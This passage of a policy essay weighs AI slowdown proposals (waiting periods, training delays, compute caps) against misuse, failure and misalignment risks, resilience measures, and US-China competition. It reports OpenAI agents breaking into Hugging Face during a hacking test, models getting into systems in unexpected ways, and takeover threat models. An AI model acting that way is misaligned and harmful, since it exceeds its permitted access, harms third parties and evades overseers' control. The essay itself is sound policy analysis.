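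These figures assume that a company does nothing to make its models more capable. A waiting period is much milder. Suppose a new model makes a company's research 20% faster than the old model did. In 90 days with the new model, the company would do as much research as in 108 days with the old one. If it has to wait 90 days to use the new model, it falls behind by 18 days of work at the old speed. The new model can make that up in 15 days, so the wait delays the company's research by 15 days.

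The delay is longer if each new model speeds up research by more than this, and it recurs with every new model. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the total delay using a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are very uncertain median estimates, and they generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Anthropic's 14-day rule, if kept in place throughout, would delay the same two milestones by about two weeks and four weeks.

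Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, got similar results for the arrival of superintelligence, estimating that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They also used the AI Futures Project's model, so both sets of estimates are wrong if that model is wrong about how much AI speeds up research.

METR's study of Anthropic allows a cruder check on how much a waiting period would delay research. It estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the change to help from AI. If AI help explained all of it, taking every AI tool away from Anthropic's researchers for 90 days would halve their speed and set them back 45 days. A waiting period takes away only the newest model, so one wait should delay them by much less.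 Outsiders can do little to check METR's estimate because, according to Diario TI, Anthropic withheld much of the evidence for commercial reasons.

The six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities the least. In Lifland's modelling, the median postponement is only two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate, because the rest of the company's research continues. At the recent pace, a three-day delay forgoes about 2% growth, compared with 30% for a complete six-week halt. The pretraining delay may still be a large commercial sacrifice. Amodei called six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

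In September, Amodei hoped for an extra year or two, but on these estimates his own proposals would provide a few months. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, think a year's delay would require a much stricter measure, a cap on the share of its computing power that a company may use to make models more capable. In their example, a company uses 64% of its computing power this way before the cap. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an explosive speed-up in AI progress by a year, but they doubt that even a year would be enough to prevent an AI takeover. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power.

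### When only the leaders stop

Open-weight models limit what the leading companies can achieve by themselves. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models' scores on benchmarks run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The lag was longer in hacking, where Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

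Suppose the leading companies halt development for six months while open-weight developers continue at their usual pace. The best open-weight model catches up with the leaders' models after three months. After six, it is three months ahead, and its time horizon is about 1.8 times as long as theirs. The longest time horizon of any model therefore grows 1.8-fold over the six months instead of 3.2-fold, which is a delay of three months. If the followers keep their pace, a halt by the leaders alone can never delay the world's best model by more than the followers' initial lag.

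The same calculation makes a halt look better for hacking. Open-weight models would only just be catching up after six months, so nearly all of the delay would be effective. But the most capable hacking models would soon be ones that anybody could download and strip of safeguards, and no company could ban a criminal from using them.

This calculation's weak point is its assumption that followers keep their pace. They learn a lot from the leaders, partly through distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow closely. The first figure is about twice Raschka's, so these estimates are rough. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, also expect a US slowdown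 to slow Chinese developers, because they would have weaker American models to distil and worse algorithms to steal.

If followers moved at half their usual speed when no one ahead of them was advancing, they would need six months to close a three-month gap, so a six-month halt by the leaders would delay the frontier by the full six months. The half-speed figure is invented. Followers would probably not slow down at once, because they could keep learning for a while from models that are already out.

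A halt also wouldn't withdraw the models people already have. As Rodriguez points out, companies could stop building more powerful models tomorrow, and everyone could go on using ChatGPT as they do today. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but once people have downloaded an open-weight model, nobody can get all the copies back.

The effect of a halt on misuse depends on when it begins. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. If open-weight models lag by six to seven months, they would match its hacking ability in October or November. They may take longer, because Mythos Preview was well ahead of the trend. A halt that began after somebody released such an open-weight model would do nothing about the attacks the model makes possible.

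### Which parts of the harm would change

The table shows which factors of the harm formula each measure could change: the number of attempts (N), the chance that each goes wrong (p), the damage (D) or the share that defences miss (s).

| Measure | Failure in use | Misuse of existing models | Misuse of future models | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal wait of 60–90 days | p falls a little later, because better successors arrive later | No direct change | N, p and D rise up to a few months later | s may fall, because testing comes before use in research; D rises later |
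| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Almost no change | No direct change | N, p and D rise days or weeks later | s may fall slightly |
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | Almost no change | s may fall if staff get better at detecting misuse | N, p and D rise a few days later | s may fall, because more staff work on monitoring and security |
| OpenAI's partial slowdown | Almost no change, because work on products continued | No direct change | p and D rise later, by an unknown amount | N fell while large runs stopped; s falls if the new safeguards work |
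| Sanders and Casar bill | p may stay higher for years | N falls only if the bill covers today's models | N, p and D rise more slowly, or stop rising where companies obey | D stops rising where companies obey |

The column for existing models is nearly empty because these measures act on training and research. If every AI company stopped training tomorrow, the fraudsters in the earlier copied-voice example would still make their $250,000, and only the banks could reduce that amount.

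A delay has its most direct effect on future misuse. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the next generation of models would add $645 million a year to the losses from fraud and hacking. Delaying those models by 90 days would avoid about $159 million, and delaying them by three days would avoid about $5 million. After either delay, the losses would rise as they would have without it. If developers obeyed an outright ban, it could prevent the added losses permanently, but criminals could still turn to developers outside the law's reach.

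A company can also hold a finished model back from the public. Anthropic has delayed the general release of some frontier models until it is better at detecting and preventing misuse, according to Business Today. This protects people from customers who would misuse the model, but capability continues to grow inside the company, so ChinaTalk does not count such a delay as pacing. Delaying release also does nothing about agents that misbehave before release, as OpenAI's did.

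A slowdown's effect on misalignment risk depends heavily on the details. A waiting period would probably not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI's agents were taking a test of their hacking ability, and a company may still test a new model during the wait. The August safeguards are more relevant to that kind of incident. Fortune reported that OpenAI increased monitoring, isolated test environments more strongly and reduced the number of weaknesses a model could exploit, all of which should lower s.

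A wait can keep a new model from being used to build its successor until people have had some time to examine it. Fourteen days may be too few. annawang expects more capable models to have problems that short tests miss, such as those that appear only in large groups of agents, in very long tasks or when a model can remember earlier work. The proposed rule would therefore start at about ten days and might rise to 90.

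### Whether anyone uses the time

Amodei agrees that slowing down is worthwhile only if companies spend the time on safeguards, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. In the invented example above, a 90-day delay that nobody uses saves $159 million once. If defenders use it to prepare and stop half of the additional losses, they save about $320 million every year for as long as the defences hold.

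Anthropic has given some evidence of what it is doing with its delay. It has moved dozens of people from training and running models to security, alignment and monitoring, and plans to move well over 100. It also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. That number is hard to interpret because most of the problems could have been trivial, and a company could fix them without delaying anything. But people who work on monitoring over the winter can't also work on pretraining, so the staff transfer and the delay are to some extent the same decision. If Lifland is right that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only a few days, the transfer is more valuable than the postponement.

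A waiting period would also hold back safety research less than a complete halt. Pachocki worried that safety research often needs better models, so slowing the models slows the research. Under Amodei's rule, safety researchers could use a new model immediately, up to three months before their colleagues in capabilities research. Companies would have to keep the two kinds of work apart, which will often be difficult because a better way of making a model follow instructions may also make it more useful.

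Extra time can help even without a plan for using it. Suppose software owners know of 6,000 serious flaws and repair 500 a month. A three-month delay would leave 1,500 fewer flaws for the next model to exploit, even if nobody did anything differently because of the slowdown. This is the best answer to people who say that a slowdown without a plan is worthless. But the delay has to last months, because in three days the same owners would repair only about 50 flaws.

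### Errors that last longer

If the main problem with AI is that it makes mistakes, slower progress may leave people relying on poor models for longer. Suppose the chatbot in the earlier medical example does $100,000 of harm a year. If the next model would halve the rate of bad answers, delaying it by 90 days would add about $12,000 of harm. This argument is correct but limited, and it is stronger for longer delays. A three-year pause would add $150,000 of harm.

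But people also use better models more. If they asked the new chatbot three times as many questions, the 90-day delay would save about $12,000 instead. Nobody can tell from the error rate alone whether the total will rise or fall.

Supporters of a slowdown can also reply that developers could keep making existing models more reliable during one. The 2023 pause letter asked for this work, and OpenAI continued to work on its products in August. Under Larsen and Dean's plan, some of the computing power that companies now use for research would go to their customers. In their example, the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. A customer could then have a model check its answers several times instead of answering just once, as it does today, which would catch some mistakes.

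It would not catch all of them. METR's results suggest that reliability has so far risen along with capability, so a developer who cannot train better models would probably give up some improvements in reliability too. This is a serious objection to a long pause or a permanent ban, but a weak one to Amodei's waiting period, which would let customers have the new model while the company's own researchers waited.

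### Cheaper access to existing abilities

Existing capabilities continue to spread during a halt because they get cheaper. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the cost falls about 1.9-fold in 90 days and 3.6-fold in six months. Some costs have fallen much faster. Scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later, a 750-fold drop.

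*Are we slowing down AI progress?*, from the investment firm Invesco, predicts that costs will keep falling during a slowdown, with distillation making today's leading capabilities cheaper within months, and counts this as good for the economy. Lower costs would also help criminals. If a model succeeds at a task 5% of the time and attempts are independent, a hacker who can afford ten attempts has a 40% chance of at least one success. After a 3.6-fold fall in costs, the same money would pay for 36 attempts and raise the chance to 84%, without any improvement in the model.

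Misuse could still grow substantially during a halt in training, mainly through N. But costs would fall without a halt too, so this growth is not an argument against a halt. A halt would still prevent the harm that needs abilities no current model has, because a model with no chance of completing an attack will fail no matter how many attempts an attacker can afford.

A halt might even slow the fall in costs, depending on what it covers, because some of the savings come from new models that are smaller or more efficient. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall benchmark score of the earlier GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis. A pause on models beyond a set level of capability would have allowed a model like Sol if the level was at or above Astra's, but a pause on all training would have blocked it. Pausing all training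 would keep dangerous abilities expensive for longer, but it would also keep the tools that hospitals and small companies need to defend themselves expensive.

### A jump when the halt ends

The last argument is that postponed progress may arrive all at once. If companies stop training large models but keep looking for better methods and buying chips, they can use everything they have accumulated in the first model after the halt. AI researchers call this an overhang. annawang cites it as one reason to restrict how a company uses a new model while letting the company train the next one.

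If half of normal progress continues to build up during a six-month halt, the first model afterwards would have a horizon 1.8 times as long as the last one before it, and the lasting delay would be three months. If all progress built up, the horizon would be 3.2 times as long and there would be no lasting delay. Lifland's result for Anthropic is close to the second case. In it, a 42-day delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by two or three days, so the company makes up about 40 days.

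A sudden jump in capabilities could be more dangerous than the same progress in small steps. Garriga-Alonso's confidence that researchers can learn from each failure depends on progress being smooth. If a company went from a model that sometimes breaks out of a test to one that could run a huge botnet, without training any models in between, it would miss the milder failures that might have warned it.

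Some slowdown designs would avoid most of this. A waiting period does not stop training, so little would accumulate. A cap on computing power for research slows the search for better methods as well as training. Regulators could also end a halt in stages by limiting how much more capable each new model may be than the last. Even after a badly designed halt, the jump in capability would come later than the same progress would have come without the halt, giving defenders those months to prepare.

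Estimates of how large a jump to expect are mostly guesswork. They rely on a model of AI progress and on reasoning about what companies would do, because frontier developers have never all stopped for long enough to find out. OpenAI interrupted Astra's training for little more than two weeks, and most of the company kept working.

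## Other ways to reduce the same risks, and the costs of slowing down

A slowdown postpones harm from future models. Other measures also protect people from the models that criminals can already use, and most of them would be worth having whatever happened to AI. Anyone who thinks misuse is the main danger should therefore ask whether those measures could reduce it as much as a slowdown would, with fewer drawbacks.

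### Measures aimed at misuse and failure

The last column gives the factors of the formula N × p × D × s that each measure mainly lowers.

| Measure | How it works | What it mainly lowers |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards and customer checks | Companies that run models block dangerous requests and verify who some customers are | N and s |
| Screening of DNA orders | Firms that make DNA look for dangerous sequences and check who ordered them | s |
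| Faster repair of software | Owners fix flaws before attackers can use them | s |
| Disease surveillance | Laboratories look for unusual infections so that doctors can act early | D |
| Liability | Courts make careless companies pay for the harm they cause | p |
| Incident reporting | Companies tell the authorities what went wrong, so that others can avoid it | p and s, later on |
| Limits on open weights | Developers keep dangerous models on their own servers | N and s |

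Safeguards and customer checks work only while a company controls access to its model. Safeguards partly worked against the bird-flu researcher Anthropic described, who had to use weaker models after they blocked the stronger ones. But the customer who got Claude Opus 5 through an unauthorised reseller avoided Anthropic's checks, and a person running a downloaded model faces none.

DNA screening works at a later step, so it doesn't matter which model the customer used. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of proposals for governments published in June, would make screening compulsory for firms that sell DNA and for makers of machines that produce it in a customer's own laboratory. If screening were voluntary, a customer refused by one firm could go to a less careful one. Screening is weaker against the new pathogens that McCallum worried about, because the software has to recognise,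 or at least predict, a hazard from its sequence.

Disease surveillance can reduce the damage even when every earlier defence has failed. If cases of a new infection double every four days, health authorities who detect it 20 days sooner will face one thirty-second as many. Anthropic wants systems that can detect any unusual pathogen, including one that nobody has listed. Detection alone doesn't prevent or cure infections, so the company also recommends stockpiling reusable respirators and developing medicines that work against many viruses.

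As a hypothetical example, if safeguards stop 60% of attempted biological attacks, screening stops 80% of the rest, and early detection halves the damage from any that succeed, the remaining harm is 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 4% of what it would be with no defences. If attackers use a downloaded model without safeguards, the figure rises to 10%. That is two and a half times as much harm, but screening and early detection still prevent 90% of the harm there would be with no defences. The calculation assumes that the defences fail independently, which is optimistic, because an attacker skilled enough to get past one is probably better than average at getting past the others.

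Software owners have to fix a flaw before attackers can exploit it. Suppose an attacker needs ten days to turn a newly published flaw into a working attack. Owners who take 60 days to install the fix are exposed for 50 days, and owners who take seven are not exposed. If a better model cuts the attacker's time to one day, even the fast owners are exposed for six days. Anthropic wants the national cybersecurity agency to be able to handle 10–100 times as many reported flaws as it does now, each in under a week. It also wants governments to send engineers to water companies, school districts and regional hospitals, which often cannot afford their own.

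#### Liability, reporting and open weights

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, thinks liability already gives AI companies enough reason to be careful, according to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026). That may be true where victims can trace their losses to a product, but liability works badly for the man with bromide poisoning, whose doctors never saw what ChatGPT had told him. Narayanan and Kapoor also list uncertainty about causes as a limit of liability, and worry that liability could discourage useful technology.

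Liability is weakest for catastrophes, because a company can't pay more than it owns. If a company worth $100 billion does $1 trillion of damage, it can pay at most a tenth of that, so its owners have only a tenth of the financial incentive they should have to prevent it. Amodei wants regulation on top of liability for this sort of risk. Mowshowitz strongly agrees, because he thinks liability is vital but not enough on its own.

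The usefulness of an incident-reporting rule depends on which incidents it covers. Anthropic proposes that large developers report critical safety incidents to a government agency within 15 days of discovering them. Its definition covers stolen model weights, catastrophic harm, death or injury from loss of control, and certain kinds of deception that point to a higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach 30 days after finding it, but the breach does not seem to fit any of these categories, so the deadline probably would not have applied. Even the Hugging Face break-in might not have qualified.

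Narayanan and Kapoor want wider monitoring that covers how people use AI as well as how it fails. They point out that entries in the public AI Incident Database come from news reports, so journalists' choices determine much of what researchers learn. Data on both use and failure would let researchers calculate failure rates, which they cannot do from current records.

Amodei wants to require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, rather than ban open-weight models, according to the news site Forkast. Tests of an open model would have to measure what the model can do without its safeguards, since users can remove them. But an American law would not directly bind the Chinese developers of the best open-weight models. Anthropic wants to hold those developers back by denying them advanced chips and cracking down on distillation, which it says can bring them within a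 few months of American companies.

### Resilience or non-proliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor divide such measures into two strategies. Non-proliferation limits who can obtain capable models, for example through export controls, licences or a ban on open weights. Resilience strengthens society's defences regardless of which AI systems exist. They want governments to pursue resilience and, with few exceptions, reject non-proliferation.

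One of their reasons is that restrictions would be hard to enforce. Many organisations have already published their code, data and training methods, and governments can easily afford even an expensive training run. Criminals can ignore licences. Inspectors might be able to watch a few enormous data centres, but as training gets cheaper they would have to watch more and smaller ones, and enforcement would become more intrusive.

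Their other reason is that concentrating AI in a few companies is itself dangerous. If thousands of products rely on one model, a weakness in it exposes all of them, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A policy that depends on keeping model weights secret fails once somebody steals them, and it leaves safety research to the few people with full access to the models. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about power, because they expect the worst effects of AI to come from people and organisations using it for their own ends.

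One fear is that products sharing a model could all fail at once. Suppose 1,000 products use one model, which has a 1% chance each year of a disastrous flaw. On average, ten products fail per year, but in any given year either all of them fail or none do. If the products are spread over ten models with independent flaws, each with the same 1% chance, the average is still ten, but a year in which every product fails is almost impossible.

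With the same figures, concentration is safer if one careless developer is enough to cause a disaster. If each developer has a 1% chance per year of losing control of a dangerous system, the annual risk is 1% with one developer and nearly 10% with ten. So the best number of developers depends on which danger is greater. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this. They recommend encouraging open models only "cautiously", and they want governments to be ready to reverse course.

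They also treat some safeguards inside models as non-proliferation, such as letting a chatbot read a user's search history to judge whether a request is malicious. They think such measures could backfire by giving AI systems more access and autonomy. That is a good objection to handing over search histories, but a weak one to an ordinary filter that blocks questions about making viruses.

The argument about non-proliferation applies only partly to a slowdown, because non-proliferation restricts who has capable models, while a slowdown restricts how fast the best models improve. A rule that slowed only the leading companies would let others catch up, and could leave AI less concentrated than it is now.

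### Attacks that outrun the defences

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that AI-assisted bioterrorism was no more an AI risk than an internet risk, because information about biological weapons was already online and the same defences would work against both. They are mostly right about defences, since a rule that restricts dangerous materials applies to anyone who tries to buy them. But AI now helps people with knowledge more than the internet does, since novices in Zhang and colleagues' study were far more accurate with AI than with the internet alone. AI may still be no more useful than the internet for learning manual skills.

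On hacking, they argued that restricting AI would be counterproductive unless the advantage shifted from defenders to attackers. It may have shifted, at least for a while, because Mythos Preview found possible flaws much faster than software owners could repair them.

Some attacks might do their damage faster than even good defences can respond. An engineered virus could spread widely before anyone had a vaccine. Power grid equipment physically destroyed in an attack could take a long time to replace, which is why Anthropic suggests a national reserve of it. For threats like these, it helps a great deal if nobody has the means to attack until the defences are ready.

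Anthropic's framework also says that the most important investments in resilience "take years to build and cannot be stood up in a crisis". A slowdown could provide some of that time, but the slowdowns currently proposed would not provide much. By Lifland's estimates, the waiting period Amodei wants would delay full automation of AI research by about two months. If a country needs three years to build a disease surveillance network, two months is about 6% of that time. Two months could matter much more to a company halfway through repairing its software.

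### What Anthropic and the White House have asked for

Anthropic asked for both testing and resilience in its June framework. Companies would have to test their models if they train them with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The tests would cover biological weapons, hacking, loss of control and automated AI research, and the companies would publish a report on these risks at least every six months. An independent evaluator would review the report and say publicly whether it agreed.

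Anthropic was less definite about what should happen when a model fails. It offered lawmakers several options, including fines, a ban on releasing further models until the company fixes the problem and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. An agency might have to go to court first, to prevent overreach.

The framework had no speed limit; Amodei added one in November. The framework also covers misalignment in much less detail than misuse. Anthropic lists dozens of detailed measures against biological attacks and hacking, but on resilience to loss of control it offers little beyond suggesting that society needs ways to detect and shut down AI systems acting outside their developers' control. Someone who worries mainly about misalignment therefore has fewer alternatives to a slowdown.

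The White House has taken a voluntary approach. On 29 September, six companies signed its Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of commitments that Trump described as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced dates for some of the commitments. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. A committee of each company's board will aim to meet by 31 January to review compliance.

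The auditors could therefore start work a month before there are any minimum standards to audit against, and the companies will write those standards themselves. The agreement seems to have no legal force, and by early October the government had not assigned anyone to enforce it, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*. One sensible aim of the controls is to stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", as OpenAI's agents did. An auditor could find and report such a problem, but the company could still carry on.

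### Delayed benefits

Some supporters of a slowdown think AI could do a lot of good. Amodei believes it could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years. In his September essay, he wrote that his father had died of a disease that researchers learned to cure only a few years later. If he is right about what AI can do, a delay will mean that some people die of diseases it would have cured in time.

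Suppose that AI will save a million lives a year once it reaches a certain level. Delaying that by 90 days would mean about 250,000 more deaths. If the delay is meant to prevent a catastrophe that would kill 100 million people, it saves lives on average only if it lowers the chance of that catastrophe by more than a quarter of a percentage point. Narayanan and Kapoor would not base policy on this kind of calculation, because the odds are guesses. But it still shows that a small reduction in the chance of a very large catastrophe could justify a serious loss.

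The real loss from a waiting period would probably be smaller. A company could sell its new model during the wait, so medical researchers would get it just as soon and would lose only some of the progress that later models would have brought. If a shortage of money or patients for clinical trials is holding treatments back, a slightly later model might hardly delay them. The loss from a long pause on training would be far larger, because researchers would go without the better models altogether.

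### Losing ground to China

President Trump rejected the calls for a slowdown within days. According to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, he said, "Whoever wins AI, wins," and that the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way. He also called the companies' fears a hoax. NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware'* reported a post in which he argued that the government already had "tremendous criminal and regulatory power" over AI companies.

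Whether his first argument works depends on how long the slowdown lasts. Raschka and ChinaTalk estimate that Chinese developers are about three to seven months behind. In the earlier example, a 90-day waiting period set a company's research back by about 15 days. It would take six such delays to use up a three-month lead, even if Chinese developers did not slow down. A one-year halt by American companies alone would be much riskier. Amodei does not propose one, and he says a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States.

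Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, also thinks the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks what a lead in AI consists of, and how a slightly better model turns into military dominance when factories, energy and alliances matter too. If AI becomes so powerful that those things no longer matter, he sees no reason to assume the United States will still control it. This is a good question for Trump, because the United States would gain little from being first to build something it can't control.

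The argument for relying on existing powers is weaker. Criminal law mostly deals with people who meant to do something wrong, and nobody at OpenAI meant its agents to attack Hugging Face. Prosecutors can also act only after an offence, while a slowdown is supposed to prevent the damage.

#### Beijing's objection

China was also unenthusiastic. Its foreign ministry warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run newspaper Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" meant to contain China, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The newspaper's criticism had some basis, since Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world, and he wants to keep advanced chips out of China while asking it to cooperate on safety. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute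 asked what that cooperation would look like from Beijing's side.

Cooperation between the United States and China could begin with steps that don't require either country to trust the other with chips. A swarm of AI agents that took over the internet would damage China too, so both governments would benefit from hearing about incidents early. During the Cold War, governments that deeply distrusted each other eventually agreed to arms control. John Strand, the owner of Black Hills Information Security, made a similar comparison in TechRadar, but he expects limits on individual companies or countries to be hard to sustain until the United States, China and the main AI companies are all negotiating.

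In late September, Trump and Xi Jinping took a first step by agreeing to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported that Xi said AI must always stay under human control, and that Trump had said before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". The agreement doesn't slow AI development, but the two governments could use the dialogue to discuss a slowdown.

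### Regulatory capture

David Sacks accused Amodei of seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry or its largest companies get regulators to serve their interests. He also wrote that AI companies were not acting purely out of altruism, because they would face enormous lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack.

The accusation of capture is hard to reconcile with what Trump said. Sacks thinks the rules would protect the industry's leaders, but Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that would bankrupt them if strongly enforced. Rules could have either effect depending on their details, so those details matter more than Amodei's motives.

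When rules favour large companies, it is usually because of fixed costs. If testing and paperwork cost $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue and 20% for one with $100 million. Anthropic's thresholds would exempt the smaller company. According to a reply from Anthropic's side, archived by the newsletter The Code, the company also wants stricter tests for the most advanced models and a slowdown that lets challengers catch up, which would hurt the leaders' business.

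That is a decent answer to the first criticism, but it makes the rules somewhat less safe. A small company could cheaply make a dangerous model by distilling a larger one, and the company would be exempt from Anthropic's rules. Anthropic suggests moving later to a threshold based on what models can do. That would cover such companies, but more small companies would then have to pay for tests.

According to Mowshowitz, Amodei opposes any weakening of liability and says that complying with new AI rules should not protect a company in court. If he gets his way, a slowdown would give companies little protection from lawsuits. Fear of lawsuits might still be part of his motive, but then liability would be having the effect Zuckerberg describes.

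Who should set the pace is still unsettled. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that competition makes the risks worse, but doesn't want AI companies to police themselves and notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, welcomes deliberate pacing but not control by "a handful of entities". Both object to private control, which is a reason to prefer a public regulator to an agreement among companies, but not a reason to let development continue at full speed.

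### Checking that nobody cheats

A slowdown works only if companies can tell whether their rivals are keeping to it. Amodei wants evaluators inside each company to check this, much as bank regulators sometimes place supervisors in banks. The evaluators would have badges and company laptops, though Mowshowitz says they do not yet have all the access the companies promised.

A waiting period would be hard to verify even with full access. Evaluators would have to confirm that nobody had used a new model to make the next one more capable, even though the company's safety researchers could use it from the first day. Musk has suggested letting competitors examine each other's models for a week or two before release. Competitors would have the skill and a strong reason to look for problems, but they would also have a reason to exaggerate what they found, and a company would not want to show its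 rivals how its model works.

An AI developer, like a model given an impossible task, has an incentive to cheat when the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty. Suppose a company gains $1 billion by breaking the rules, has a 10% chance of getting caught, and loses the gain if it does. The fine has to exceed $9 billion before cheating stops paying on average. If inspectors catch 80% of cheats, $250 million is enough. Better inspection can therefore greatly reduce the need for ruinous fines.

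Checking another country is harder still, because no fine will deter a government that controls its own inspectors. The Institute for Progress recommends that the United States use its new dialogue with China to prepare to verify an agreement, and that national AI institutes in other countries develop the tools for doing so. Governments would need this groundwork before they could make a credible deal, so even people who do not yet want a slowdown have reason to support starting it.

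### Which costs are worth paying

If misuse is the main risk, the direct measures should come first, since they also work against models that are already out. It also makes sense to slow the release of new models, particularly those that are much better at hacking, as Anthropic did when it gave Mythos Preview to defenders first. The company loses some sales and its customers lose some benefits, but research can continue, so the delay does little to weaken the country's competitive position. Inspectors can also easily check compliance, because releases are public.

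Slowing research inside companies would do less to prevent misuse, because criminals can't use a model they can't reach. It would still help somewhat, since models leak, thieves steal them and competitors copy them. But a person who cares only about misuse has little reason to accept years of delayed medicine, inspectors in every research team or a large loss of ground to a hostile government that might itself misuse AI.

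Those sacrifices are easier to justify if misalignment is the main risk. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before the research model behind most of the attack had any customers, so checks on customers and delays in release would not have helped. To reduce that risk, developers would have to slow down the research itself, and outsiders would have to be able to check that they had. A lead over China is also worth less if neither country can control what it is building.

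Entrenching a few companies is a serious drawback if the danger is people using AI for their own ends, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right to put it near the centre of their case. Having fewer developers has an advantage, though, if the danger is one developer losing control of its AI, because a regulator can watch five companies more closely than fifty.
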